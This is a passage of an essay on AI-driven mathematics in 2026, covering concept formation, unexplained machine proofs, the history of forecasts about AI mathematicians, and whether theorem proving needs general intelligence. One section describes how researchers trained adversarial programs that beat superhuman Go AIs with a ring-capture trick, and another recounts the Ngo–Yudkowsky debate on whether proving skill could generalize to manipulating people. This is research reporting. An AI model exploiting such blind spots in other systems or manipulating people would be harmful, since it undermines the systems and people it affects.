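People chose the unit distance problem, the Riemann hypothesis and the other famous targets of 2026. Companies had good reasons to aim their models at known problems, since the solutions make headlines and a program can often check them. We can therefore learn little from the record about how well the models would choose problems for themselves.

Machines have helped people find questions. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes a project in which machine learning revealed an unexpected relationship between algebraic and geometric measurements of knots. Mathematicians turned it into a precise statement and proved it. Moradifam argues that AI may point to promising patterns but can't settle what the mathematical community should find interesting. This is partly true by definition, because only mathematicians can decide what interests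 mathematicians, but a machine could become very good at predicting their decisions.

People do not always choose problems well either. Klainerman says that we learn little about real fluids from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, because the flows it constructs are highly unphysical and probably unstable. He would rather know whether fluid flows stay smooth for all starting conditions outside some exceptional set. If he is right, the model solved a less useful problem because people had put a million-dollar prize on it.

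### Forming concepts

Concepts serve partly to save human effort. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medalist, makes this point with a problem that AlphaProof solved at the 2024 Olympiad. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a stays the same for all large n. The only answer is a = b = 1.

AlphaProof solved the problem by looking at remainders after division by ab + 1. If a = 2 and b = 3, for example, then ab + 1 = 7. The number 7 divides both 2ⁿ + 3 and 3ⁿ + 2 when n is 5, 11, 17 and so on, but neither when n is 6, 12 or 18, so their greatest common divisor keeps changing. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, instead used remainders modulo one prime at a time. This lets a person divide and take logarithms much as in school algebra, so the work is easier to keep in one's head. AlphaProof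 has different limits on memory and time, so primes had no particular advantage for it.

Venkatesh infers that machines can substitute for concepts, since both let people handle arguments that would otherwise be too long. He once built an elaborate theory to determine whether a single number was positive or negative, and says he wouldn't have bothered if a machine could have found the sign. He also thinks that machines may change the concepts of mathematics so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future could barely understand each other. A machine that proves theorems without introducing concepts may therefore be unable to form them, or may not need them.

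Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tested concept formation directly by asking whether a program could rediscover homology, which uses algebra to detect holes in a shape. Their data described surfaces made of triangles. One sphere had 315 corners, 939 edges and 626 faces, and one torus (the surface of a doughnut) had 313, 939 and 626. Corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for any sphere and 0 for any torus, however one divides the surface into triangles.

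Homology explains this difference by counting loops. The torus has 627 independent closed loops of edges, and 625 come from the outlines of patches of triangles. The other two run around the tube and around the hole. The number of these remaining loops is called the first Betti number. The sphere has 625 independent loops, all from outlines, so its first Betti number is 0. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1758 that corners minus edges plus faces always equals 2, but mathematicians arrived at the Betti number much later, while trying to prove the formula and deal with its counterexamples.

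The system imitates that history with two agents that learn by trial and error. A conjecturing agent fits logical and arithmetical formulas to the data. A skeptical agent controls which surfaces the conjecturing agent sees, so it can present counterexamples to a formula. A prover then tries to prove each statement. The conjecturing agent gets its largest reward for a statement that is provable and not trivial, and the skeptical agent loses the same amount. Neither gets a reward for using Euler's formula or the Betti number.

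Without the skeptic, the proof feedback or any learning, the formula search produced 750 statements, and none contained either quantity. The full system used the Betti number in 5.7% of its statements. This fell to 3.2% without the reward for provable statements and to 4.6% without the skeptic, though the 4.6% and 5.7% figures have overlapping margins of error. On this data, only the full system linked the two quantities in a meaningful statement.

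The system had a lot of help. Aggarwal and colleagues gave it both 627 and 625 for the torus, and similar numbers for every other surface, so it needed only one subtraction to get the Betti number. Lenat's AM had similar help. The experiment is better evidence that trying to prove things steers a search toward useful concepts than that a machine can invent them from scratch.

Aggarwal and colleagues also gave the numbers, without labels, to five general-purpose models and asked for a mathematically interesting formula. Each model made 60 attempts using six different prompts, and ten more with a strong hint about shape:

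| Model | Recognized homology, no strong hint | With a strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12 of 60 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0 of 60 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 60 | 1 of 10 |

These models had read about homology many times in training, so their failures are surprising. Still, Astra's answers were better than its scores indicate. A typical one described every row exactly, using a variable s that is always 1 or −1. Corners minus edges plus faces equals s + 1, so s separates the spheres from the tori. Astra found the crucial number but didn't say what it meant. Fable's success is hard to interpret, because most models trained after the paper's first version came out could describe it. The test shows that a model can excel at proving theorems and still miss the meaning of a simple pattern.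 It doesn't measure whether a model can invent a concept, since homology already exists.

Some of the 2026 proofs contain new ideas, such as the construction in the Unique Games proof, and mathematicians have already reused techniques like those in the unit distance proof. A construction made for one proof becomes a concept when other people start to use it, but most of these results are only weeks or months old. Aggarwal and colleagues say that no AI has independently produced a concept as clear and significant as homology. That seems right, though very few human mathematicians have done so either.

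### Building theories

Klainerman has a more general reason to doubt that machines will create new theories. AI systems improve by raising a score that people define, and he asks what score could have led to the discovery of calculus or evolution. He adds that language models learn from finished papers, which leave out the thinking that led to the ideas.

The homology experiment weakens the first argument a little, because its agents found a useful concept while pursuing simpler goals, without anyone having to write a formula for what makes a concept interesting. The second argument is harder to test, since human students also learn mostly from finished work, though they have teachers and their own failed attempts too.

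Lean's library gives a more practical test of theory building, because a proof can join it only in a form that others can reuse. In early 2026 the start-up Math Inc produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The code was correct, but its roughly 200,000 lines had no clear structure for later work to build on. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls the work of making such code general and reusable "canonization", and it often means changing the definitions. That spring, Bessis wrote that the best models' ability to do this "barely exceed[ed] zero".

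By November the machines could at least shorten a proof. According to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the 17-million-line Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines. They also released an edition meant for reading, about four times that length. A shorter proof is easier to study, but nobody has yet found in it the kind of theory that Galois found behind Abel's result.

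### Explaining

Models are already useful for explaining mathematics that people understand. Klainerman, despite his doubts, uses AI to explain papers to him. New machine proofs have been harder to understand. After the first round of First Proof in February 2026, Daniel Litt complained that the main ideas in the AI solutions were often completely unclear. In an essay that Bessis quotes, Litt wrote that human authors tend to invent terms and objects to capture what they are doing, whereas the models "usually just plow ahead".

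People have therefore done much of the explaining. Outside mathematicians wrote the companion paper on the unit distance proof. When GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle produced a Lean solution to another Erdős problem in early 2026, the mathematician Sothanaphan turned it into an ordinary written argument, as Moradifam recounts.

This division of labor may not last. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, particularly because of its effect on young mathematicians, but that doesn't make it false. Bessis shares much of Klainerman's view of mathematics but expects machines to eventually surpass people at every kind of mathematical creativity, including canonization.

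### Known to be true, but not why

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a theorem can be proved without humans understanding the proof. Bessis had imagined a company announcing a Lean proof of it that was two million lines long and that nobody could understand. The real Lean proof was more than eight times longer. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and that the true length was about 60,000 pages.

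Mathematicians can use the theorem right away, even if they don't understand its proof. Many earlier results assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only the version Alpöge proved no longer need the assumption. One of them concerns a fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller devised in 1976. Running Miller's check with about 106,000 different starting values is enough to be certain that a 100-digit number is prime, but that guarantee depended on the generalized hypothesis until Alpöge's proof.

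Mathematicians lack an explanation. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", Kevin Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Without an explanation, it is hard to tell which steps are essential, whether the method would work on related problems or whether a much simpler argument exists. Number theorists cared about the hypothesis largely because they hoped a proof would answer such questions.

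They are making some progress. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements in classical language. It doesn't prove any of the thirteen outright, so a reader still has to trust the Lean code for the hardest part. But thirteen precise statements are much easier to study than millions of lines of code.

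Terence Tao treats this as a matter of degree. Torres reports that Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on November 20 from most to least "digested". A readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first, followed by a readable but incomplete one about Navier–Stokes, and then the Riemann proof. Tao has also urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for digesting the proof.

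Mathematicians have accepted theorems like this before. No one is expected to understand the whole classification of finite simple groups, and a computer checked too many cases of the four-color theorem for anyone to verify by hand. Moradifam expects such results to become common and mathematicians to use them as tools. Bessis thinks that is fine when the answer has a use. He would spend $10 billion on computing for equations that speed up the design of a fusion reactor, even if nobody understood the results for a century, but he wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. His view slightly undervalues certainty, because once a theorem is proved, mathematicians can stop looking for a counterexample and work on understanding why the theorem is true.

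### Litt's library of all proofs

Litt has asked what would happen if superintelligent AIs wrote a library containing every possible proof. Mathematicians could read anything in it but could never add a proof of their own. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports Litt's answer that they would be thrilled and would "immediately get to work", because their job is to understand things, and that job would remain.

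The argument shows that mathematics would still be worth doing if there were nothing left to prove, but not that machines would be unable to do the other parts of mathematics. Nearly all the proofs in such a library would be as dull as those produced by listing every string of symbols, so readers would need help finding the good ones. A machine might be the best at giving that help, and at teaching.

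People often confuse the question of whether machines can choose problems, form concepts and explain results with the question of whether people would still want to do those things. Experiments like the one on homology can help to answer the first question. The answer to the second could be yes even if machines did all of those things better. Klainerman's claim that automating proof would leave mathematicians their central creative tasks depends on the answers to both questions. Bessis's argument depends only on the second. He points out that people still go to the gym, though industrial robots are far stronger.

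Thurston's view also supports only the second claim. If the aim of mathematics is human understanding, a machine can't understand it for us, any more than it can exercise for us. But it could still do most of the work of making mathematics understandable.

Someone can also want to do mathematics and be unable to make a living at it. Universities have mostly rewarded mathematicians for proving things first, and Bessis fears that those who have nothing else to offer will lose their value within a few years. The people who build Lean's library had spent years formalizing Viazovska's theorems when Math Inc finished first. They still wanted a clean, reusable version, but the company had already received the credit for the first formalization.

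## How surprising was it?

Nearly everyone who predicted a date for machine mathematics chose one that was too late, often by decades. AI researchers also expected research mathematics to be one of the last things machines would master, although there were long-standing reasons to expect it early.

### Reasons to expect it early

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the eyesight and movement of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so we are extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, so we are bad at it and find it hard.

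Richard Ngo similarly argued in 2021 that evolution has hardly optimized human brains for science, so it should be easier to build a machine that equals Einstein at science than one that equals people at things they evolved to do. The argument applies at least as well to mathematics, since our ancestors' survival didn't depend on proving theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed with the literal claim but thought that Ngo underestimated how much science has in common with other skills.

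Multiplication shows how low the human standard can be. A person needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, while a computer needs a few billionths of a second. If proving theorems is similar, even the best mathematicians are not very hard to beat. But we can't tell from this argument when machines will beat them. It was just as good in 1960, and symbolic provers didn't get far in most of mathematics over the next fifty years. People may also prove theorems using very good abilities that evolved for other purposes, which would make them harder to beat.

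The other reason is that a program can check proofs, so a machine can train without waiting for a person to grade its work. Few other intellectual jobs have feedback this reliable and easy to get.

### Reasons to expect it late

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a writer with a background in pure mathematics, used the state of automatic theorem proving to argue that there had been little progress toward general AI. Timothy Gowers and Mohan Ganesalingam had just written a program that solved only very routine problems that required no ideas. Sinick knew of no program that could do better without human help or heavy tailoring to one theorem, and he thought Gowers would have mentioned one if it existed.

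Sinick also named a test. A program that could find proofs of the Sylow theorems would be strong evidence of progress toward general AI. These theorems are about groups, which are sets whose elements can be multiplied and divided. The first one implies that any group with 12 elements contains a smaller group with exactly 4, because 4 is the highest power of 2 that divides 12. (It need not contain one with 6, though 6 also divides 12.) One proof goes like this:

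1. There are 495 ways to choose 4 of the 12 elements.
2. Multiplying all the elements of such a set by one element of the group gives another set of 4. This sorts the 495 sets into families, and the size of each family divides 12.
3. Since 495 is odd, at least one family contains an odd number of sets, which must be 1 or 3.
4. Take a set from that family. The group elements that leave it unchanged form a group themselves, and its size is 12 divided by the size of the family, so it is 12 or 4. It can't be more than 4, because these elements send any one member of the set to different members, and there are only 4. So its size is 4.

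Every step is easy once someone thinks of looking at all 495 sets, most of which are not groups. Nothing in the theorem suggests doing that. Sinick argued that programs could follow rules but could not come up with such ideas.

This was a fair description of 2013, but a weak basis for a forecast. One reader replied that a lack of recent progress is a good reason for pessimism only until someone can point to a relevant change. The reader suggested that a prover that used probabilities to choose the most promising branch of its search might bring large advances within ten or twenty years. The reader admitted that the guesses would have to be good, since guesses that were right 90% of the time would allow a much deeper search, while guesses right 60% of the time would mostly waste computing power. AlphaProof, which used a network trained to make good guesses, won its silver medal eleven years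 later.

Sinick's test no longer works as he stated it, because language models were trained on many proofs of the Sylow theorems. But the models of 2026 have passed a harder version by finding proofs that nobody had written down before.

### The surveys of AI researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015. Random subsets of them estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. These are some of the dates by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance:

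| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 5.6 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 | 2026 |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 33 | 2049 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 33.8 | 2050 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 43.4 | 2059 |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 45 | 2061 |

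The researchers expected publishable theorems to be the last of the 32 milestones, less than two years before machines would do everything better than people. They apparently thought of a machine mathematician as close to a complete artificial mind.

The exact dates deserve little trust, because only 31 researchers answered the question about theorems and the answers depended on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast rose from 45 years to 122. The wording is less likely to explain the order of the milestones, since respondents answered the same kind of question about each one.

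A median can also make a forecast look more confident than it was. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people within nine years, by 2025. Proving theorems is one of those tasks, so a consistent forecaster would have given machines at least a 10% chance of doing it better than people by then.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, repeated the exercise in the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. VentureBeat reports that the researchers expected 35 of 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. One of the four exceptions was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which they expected to take 17 years. They expected AI to take longer to prove publishable theorems (22 years) and to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems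 (27 years). OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years after the survey.

Whether machines have passed the 2016 theorem milestone depends on how strictly one reads it. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a later survey that reused the question, specifies that the machine must work "routinely and autonomously" and generate the theorems it proves. The models of 2026 mostly proved statements people gave them, so they have not clearly met that last condition. They met the Putnam milestone about 24 years early.

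The same researchers' forecasts for mathematics were wrong by decades, but their short-term forecasts were slightly better than guessing. In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, gave them a Brier score of 0.21 for the short-term forecasts. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

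### What mathematicians expected

In late 2024 Epoch AI interviewed the Fields medalists Richard Borcherds, Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, along with the Olympiad expert Evan Chen. All four thought machines could in principle do mathematical research without people. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years, and gave little weight to claims that machines would never really understand mathematics. Strong chess players had told him the same thing about chess decades earlier, and the computers "just kept on getting better and better".

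Tao was more cautious. He did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, and thought full automation within a decade might take something like a Manhattan Project. He and Chen pointed out that many specialties have only a dozen or so relevant papers to learn from, and that published papers leave out failures. Tao also thought the models of the time were especially poor at learning from a failed attempt.

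Less than two years later, a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture without a person supplying the idea. If "research" includes choosing the questions, Tao's forecast could still be right, but the obstacles held back proving for much less time than he expected. Epoch AI had noted that training models by reinforcement learning to improve their own chains of reasoning might get around them.

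The mathematicians' predictions about formal proofs were closer. Borcherds thought AI was nearly able to formalize much of human mathematics, and Tao expected to be explaining proofs to a helpful proof assistant within about five years. Chen expected language models to be very good at suggesting conjectures, because they can compare distant fields that human specialists connect only by chance. So far the models have been more impressive at connecting distant fields to prove other people's conjectures.

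### The Olympiad prediction

The best-documented forecast came from a November 2021 argument between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Yudkowsky thought AI progress came in unpredictable jumps, while Christiano thought it was mostly gradual. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

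Christiano at first called a gold medal by 2024 surprising "at something like the 1% level" and put the chance by the end of 2025 below 4%. He then considered how a very impressive prover would have done at ten past Olympiads. Gold seemed unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and possible in two. He raised his estimate to 8% because he had forgotten how often four of the six problems were enough for gold, and because some hard-looking problems seemed easy for a machine. Yudkowsky's estimate was at least 16%.

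Under the terms in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), an AI built before the contest had to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad within the usual time limits. It did not have to be open source. A silver or bronze medal would not count, though Christiano thought either was much more likely, at perhaps 20%.

Provers were still weak at the time. OpenAI had just announced one that solved two problems adapted from the Olympiad. In one of them, the model's main contribution was to supply an existing Lean tactic with the fact that the squares of b − a, c − b and c − a are never negative. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, a summary from early 2022, also records two predictions for the date of the first gold medal from the forecasting site Metaculus. The simple community forecast was December 2032, and a weighted version was April 2035.

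OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and a comment below Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result. Christiano had raised his estimate mainly because a machine might get a lucky exam on which solving four problems was enough for gold, but in 2025 it took five.

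Christiano was right in a separate prediction, which gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. He defined the hardest problem as problem 6, unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025, both gold-winning models missed problem 6, which was combinatorics.

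### Scoring the prediction

Christiano proposed keeping score in bits. The credit one forecaster gains over another is

log₂(p / q),

where p is the probability that the first forecaster gave to what happened and q is the probability that the second gave. For the gold medal this is log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

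One bit doubles the odds, so someone who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to have the better picture of AI should move to 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, a probability of two-thirds. Someone who had favored Christiano by 10 to 1 should still favor him by 5 to 1. If Yudkowsky had then lost about eight more predictions at the same odds, his advantage would have disappeared.

Yudkowsky deserves only a little credit for being less surprised, because both men expected the machines to fail. He gave failure an 84% chance. By the same arithmetic, the result carried 3.6 bits of surprise for the man who gave it an 8% chance, about as much as a coin landing heads between three and four times in a row. For Yudkowsky, who gave it 16%, it carried 2.6 bits.

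Even one bit may be too large an update. Christiano wrote in a footnote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much. One commenter on his post would have given Yudkowsky only about 5% more weight. Another thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the probability above 16%. Christiano found this plausible, though he expected most academics in AI to agree with him. In early 2023, one forecaster bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026.

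Christiano said in advance that a gold medal would change his mind about AI in general, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he did not think it would reveal much about "deep facts about intelligence", since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems. Another of his forecasts was less accurate than the one about gold. His median guess for late 2026, made with almost no thought, was that machines would solve 10% of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and a common type of inequality. AlphaProof eventually solved 58% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry.

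### FrontierMath and the Riemann hypothesis

Forecasters still guessed too low after the gold medals. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard problems, some at research level, that more than 60 mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most, had predicted that models would solve 32% of the problems by the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd reports that they had solved 94% by September.

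The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters even more. Mowshowitz shows that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026, and was 2035 just before the announcement in November. Many users of the site rarely revise their forecasts, so they probably expected a proof somewhat earlier than that, though nowhere near 2026. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake was overlooking that someone might be asking because a proof already existed.

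A simple calculation suggests that these forecasts were unreasonable even without hindsight about the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to settle 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December. At that rate, a typical problem on the list had about an 8% chance of being settled in any 40 days. Even at a quarter of that rate, the Riemann hypothesis had a 2% chance, and the median date for a proof was 2030. The count includes some results that came after the Riemann proof, so a forecaster in mid-November would have seen a somewhat lower rate. But hundreds of results had been public since October 6, including a weaker version of the hypothesis. Someone who took them seriously would not have expected the proof that month, but would have thought it possible.

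In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano how far ahead anyone can reliably say that something won't happen yet, and guessed about two years in most cases. The crowd could not do this for the Riemann hypothesis even a week ahead, and it may then have overreacted. Mowshowitz quotes a report that a prediction market's odds of P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thinks 5% was too low but the jump was too large.

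### What people expected of a narrow mathematician

A powerful but narrow prover would not have surprised either side of the 2021 discussions. Ngo suggested training an AI to prove theorems by having one system set problems for another, and expected it could become far better than people at this without any goals in the outside world. It might understand mathematics more deeply than people do, but nothing else.

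Yudkowsky thought that mathematical skill overlapped more with other abilities than Ngo realized, but he did not rule out a narrow prover. He imagined a machine that proved the abc conjecture, a famous problem about sums of whole numbers, by memorizing a huge number of shallow patterns learned through self-play, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He was not sure this would work. But he thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build if it did not have to be an agent with goals, though he admitted he might be wrong.

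He was more specific about the design. He said a mathematician built like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to direct its search. He also told Christiano that the field seemed to be waiting for a trick comparable to the one that had made DeepMind's Go program possible. AlphaProof fits this description well, but the systems that later solved famous problems do not seem to. OpenAI said its unit distance model was not set up to search through proof strategies, and most of the October results came from a single prompt. Reinforcement learning had taught the models to direct their own reasoning, so they may not have needed a separate framework.

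Christiano was right and wrong about the opposite things. He predicted that developers would build powerful systems mostly by training them to imitate people, then refining them with a smaller amount of feedback on longer tasks. He thought this was more likely than theorem proving working well, but the general method he expected later produced the mathematical success he had doubted.

### The date, the order or the kind of system

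The date was surprising, but not wildly so for anyone who had kept an open mind. A forecaster who gave a gold medal an 8% chance had no reason to abandon a whole view of AI when it happened. AI solved its first famous open problem ten months after the gold medals, and that speed surprised some people less than the gold medal itself. In 2023 Christiano guessed that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long as Olympiad problems, but that the extra difficulty was much smaller than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which came out nearly three years apart.

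The researchers' more revealing mistake was the order in which they expected machines to master tasks. If every milestone had arrived twenty years early, they would only have misjudged the speed of progress. But robots were not folding laundry as fast as a shop employee by 2022, and they still do not wire houses. The researchers had ranked tasks roughly by how much intelligence people seem to need for them. Moravec's paradox, which had been well known for decades, gave a better ranking.

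The success of general-purpose models surprised people who had expected a mathematical counterpart of AlphaZero. In the 2023 discussion, one participant thought we would probably get extremely good mathematical AIs that were incompetent at most real-world tasks, much as AlphaZero's Go network can't do anything except play Go. This was nearly right for the Olympiad, where Harmonic's specialized prover solved as many problems in 2025 as the general-purpose models did. It was wrong for research, where general-purpose models reached that level first, though they had no narrow competitor of comparable size. Hardly anyone in these discussions had predicted that the first machines to outdo mathematicians at proving theorems would contain so little machinery designed for mathematics.

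## Does proving theorems take general intelligence?

The researchers who expected machines to master research mathematics so late apparently thought that doing so requires most of the abilities of a human mind. An earlier generation thought the same about chess and was wrong. The chess example doesn't settle the question for mathematics, partly because the machines that proved the famous theorems of 2026 could already do many other things.

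### The precedent of chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had built the Logic Theorist, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". This was a natural view, since a good player plans ahead, guesses what the opponent intends and picks out two or three promising moves from dozens. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist recalls the attitude of the 1960s that if we could solve chess, we could certainly do anything.

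Douglas Hofstadter made a more specific guess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules its builders had tuned with help from grandmasters. It couldn't play checkers or discuss poetry. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, during Kasparov's first match against the machine. He said you can bypass deep thinking in chess, much as you can fly without flapping your wings.

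The mistake was to assume that playing chess well requires whatever people need to do it. People can look at only a few positions a second, so they need good judgment about which ones to look at. Deep Blue could look at so many that much cruder judgment was enough.

The same argument came up over Go. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's AlphaGo was a big deal, and a commenter in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that his reasoning proved too much, because people use the same kind of brain tissue for chess and Go. If matching people at Go was a step toward general intelligence because they play it with general-purpose brains, then matching them at chess should have been one too. The objection applies equally to mathematics, which people also do with the brains they use for everything else.

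Chess is still a much easier case than mathematics. Hanson told AI Impacts that experienced AI researchers react to a success like AlphaGo by listing the assumptions that made the problem easier. In chess, both players can see the whole position, the rules never change, only a few dozen moves are legal on each turn, and every game has a clear result. Formal mathematics also has fixed rules and a clear result, but a prover can introduce any expression at any step. So although Deep Blue showed that a task can seem to need general intelligence without needing it, it didn't show that mathematics is such a task.

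### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Narrow skill can also have surprising gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does, and plays better than any person. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

The attacking program beat KataGo with a trick rather than by playing Go well. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured all of it. KataGo usually didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program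 without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, but researchers trained new attackers that still beat it.

Beginners at Go learn that a connected group lives or dies as a whole. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches this rule for the shapes that come up in normal games but not for large rings. It still beats professionals who play in the usual way, so it didn't need an idea that people consider elementary to play far better than they do in nearly every game.

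A theorem prover with similar blind spots might do very well. In Go, an opponent can steer toward the kind of position a program misjudges. Nobody chooses open problems to exploit a prover's blind spots, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the only harm from a blind spot is a theorem left unproved. A machine could therefore prove more than all living mathematicians without understanding some things that a first-year student does. The blind spots would matter most for problems that need an idea unlike anything in its training.

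### Ngo's prover and Yudkowsky's handaxes

In September 2021, while arguing about AI risk, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether mathematical skill can be separated from other skills. If it can, people could build extremely powerful AI mathematicians that aren't also good at getting their way in the world.

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Ngo cited GPT-3 as evidence that the superhuman prover he imagined would need no goals in the outside world, because GPT-3 could do a fair amount of reasoning while hardly pursuing goals. He would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated environments before they could reason.

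Yudkowsky replied that Ngo's estimate had a predictable bias. Someone who doesn't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine that abilities are more separate than they are. People prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they apply to chipping stone handaxes and to other people. Anyone who understood how they do it, he thought, would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could generalize to making handaxes and manipulating people. (Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any one of his replies as his main argument.)

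Yudkowsky gave the evolutionary side of the argument when he talked with Christiano later that month. Our ancestors never built nuclear plants, but brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people were general enough to master the physics, chemistry and metallurgy involved. Chimpanzees can't do any of this, although they differ from us by relatively few genes. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

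This is good evidence about people, who have not had time to evolve a separate ability for algebra, but weaker evidence about machines. Human mathematical ability had to come from brains that evolved for survival, whereas a developer can train a network on proofs from the beginning. The argument explains why human mathematicians can also make tools and form friendships. But Kasparov's chess skill had the same origin, and Deep Blue beat him without general intelligence.

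Ngo pointed out the opposite bias, that we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much too ready to assume that anything that can see can also hear. Hofstadter's guess about chess looks like this mistake, but we can't infer from either bias how separate mathematics is from other abilities.

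They also disagreed about what mathematics is like. Ngo thought it relied much more on pattern recognition than running a company does, since a chief executive needs motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. Yudkowsky answered that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Both descriptions fit a proof in Lean. To prove "A and B", a prover splits the task into two goals, A and B, and works on each. But those goals are statements in a formal language, and a program can prove them without representing anything outside Lean.

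### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky explained his view by analogy, saying it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to being able to drive blue ones. Training finds whatever patterns keep a red car on the road, and those patterns don't depend on its color. The system would therefore be able to drive a blue car, or very nearly able to, even if it never does or needs to.

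Whether the comparison fits depends on how much two tasks have in common. Chess and Go differ in more than surface details, since a network that AlphaZero trained on one can't play the other. The differences between two branches of mathematics may be mostly superficial, at least for the models that proved theorems in number theory, geometry and computer science. The dispute is over tasks that have less in common with mathematics. Ngo thought of modeling the real world as a continuous scale, from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people running around in bodies.

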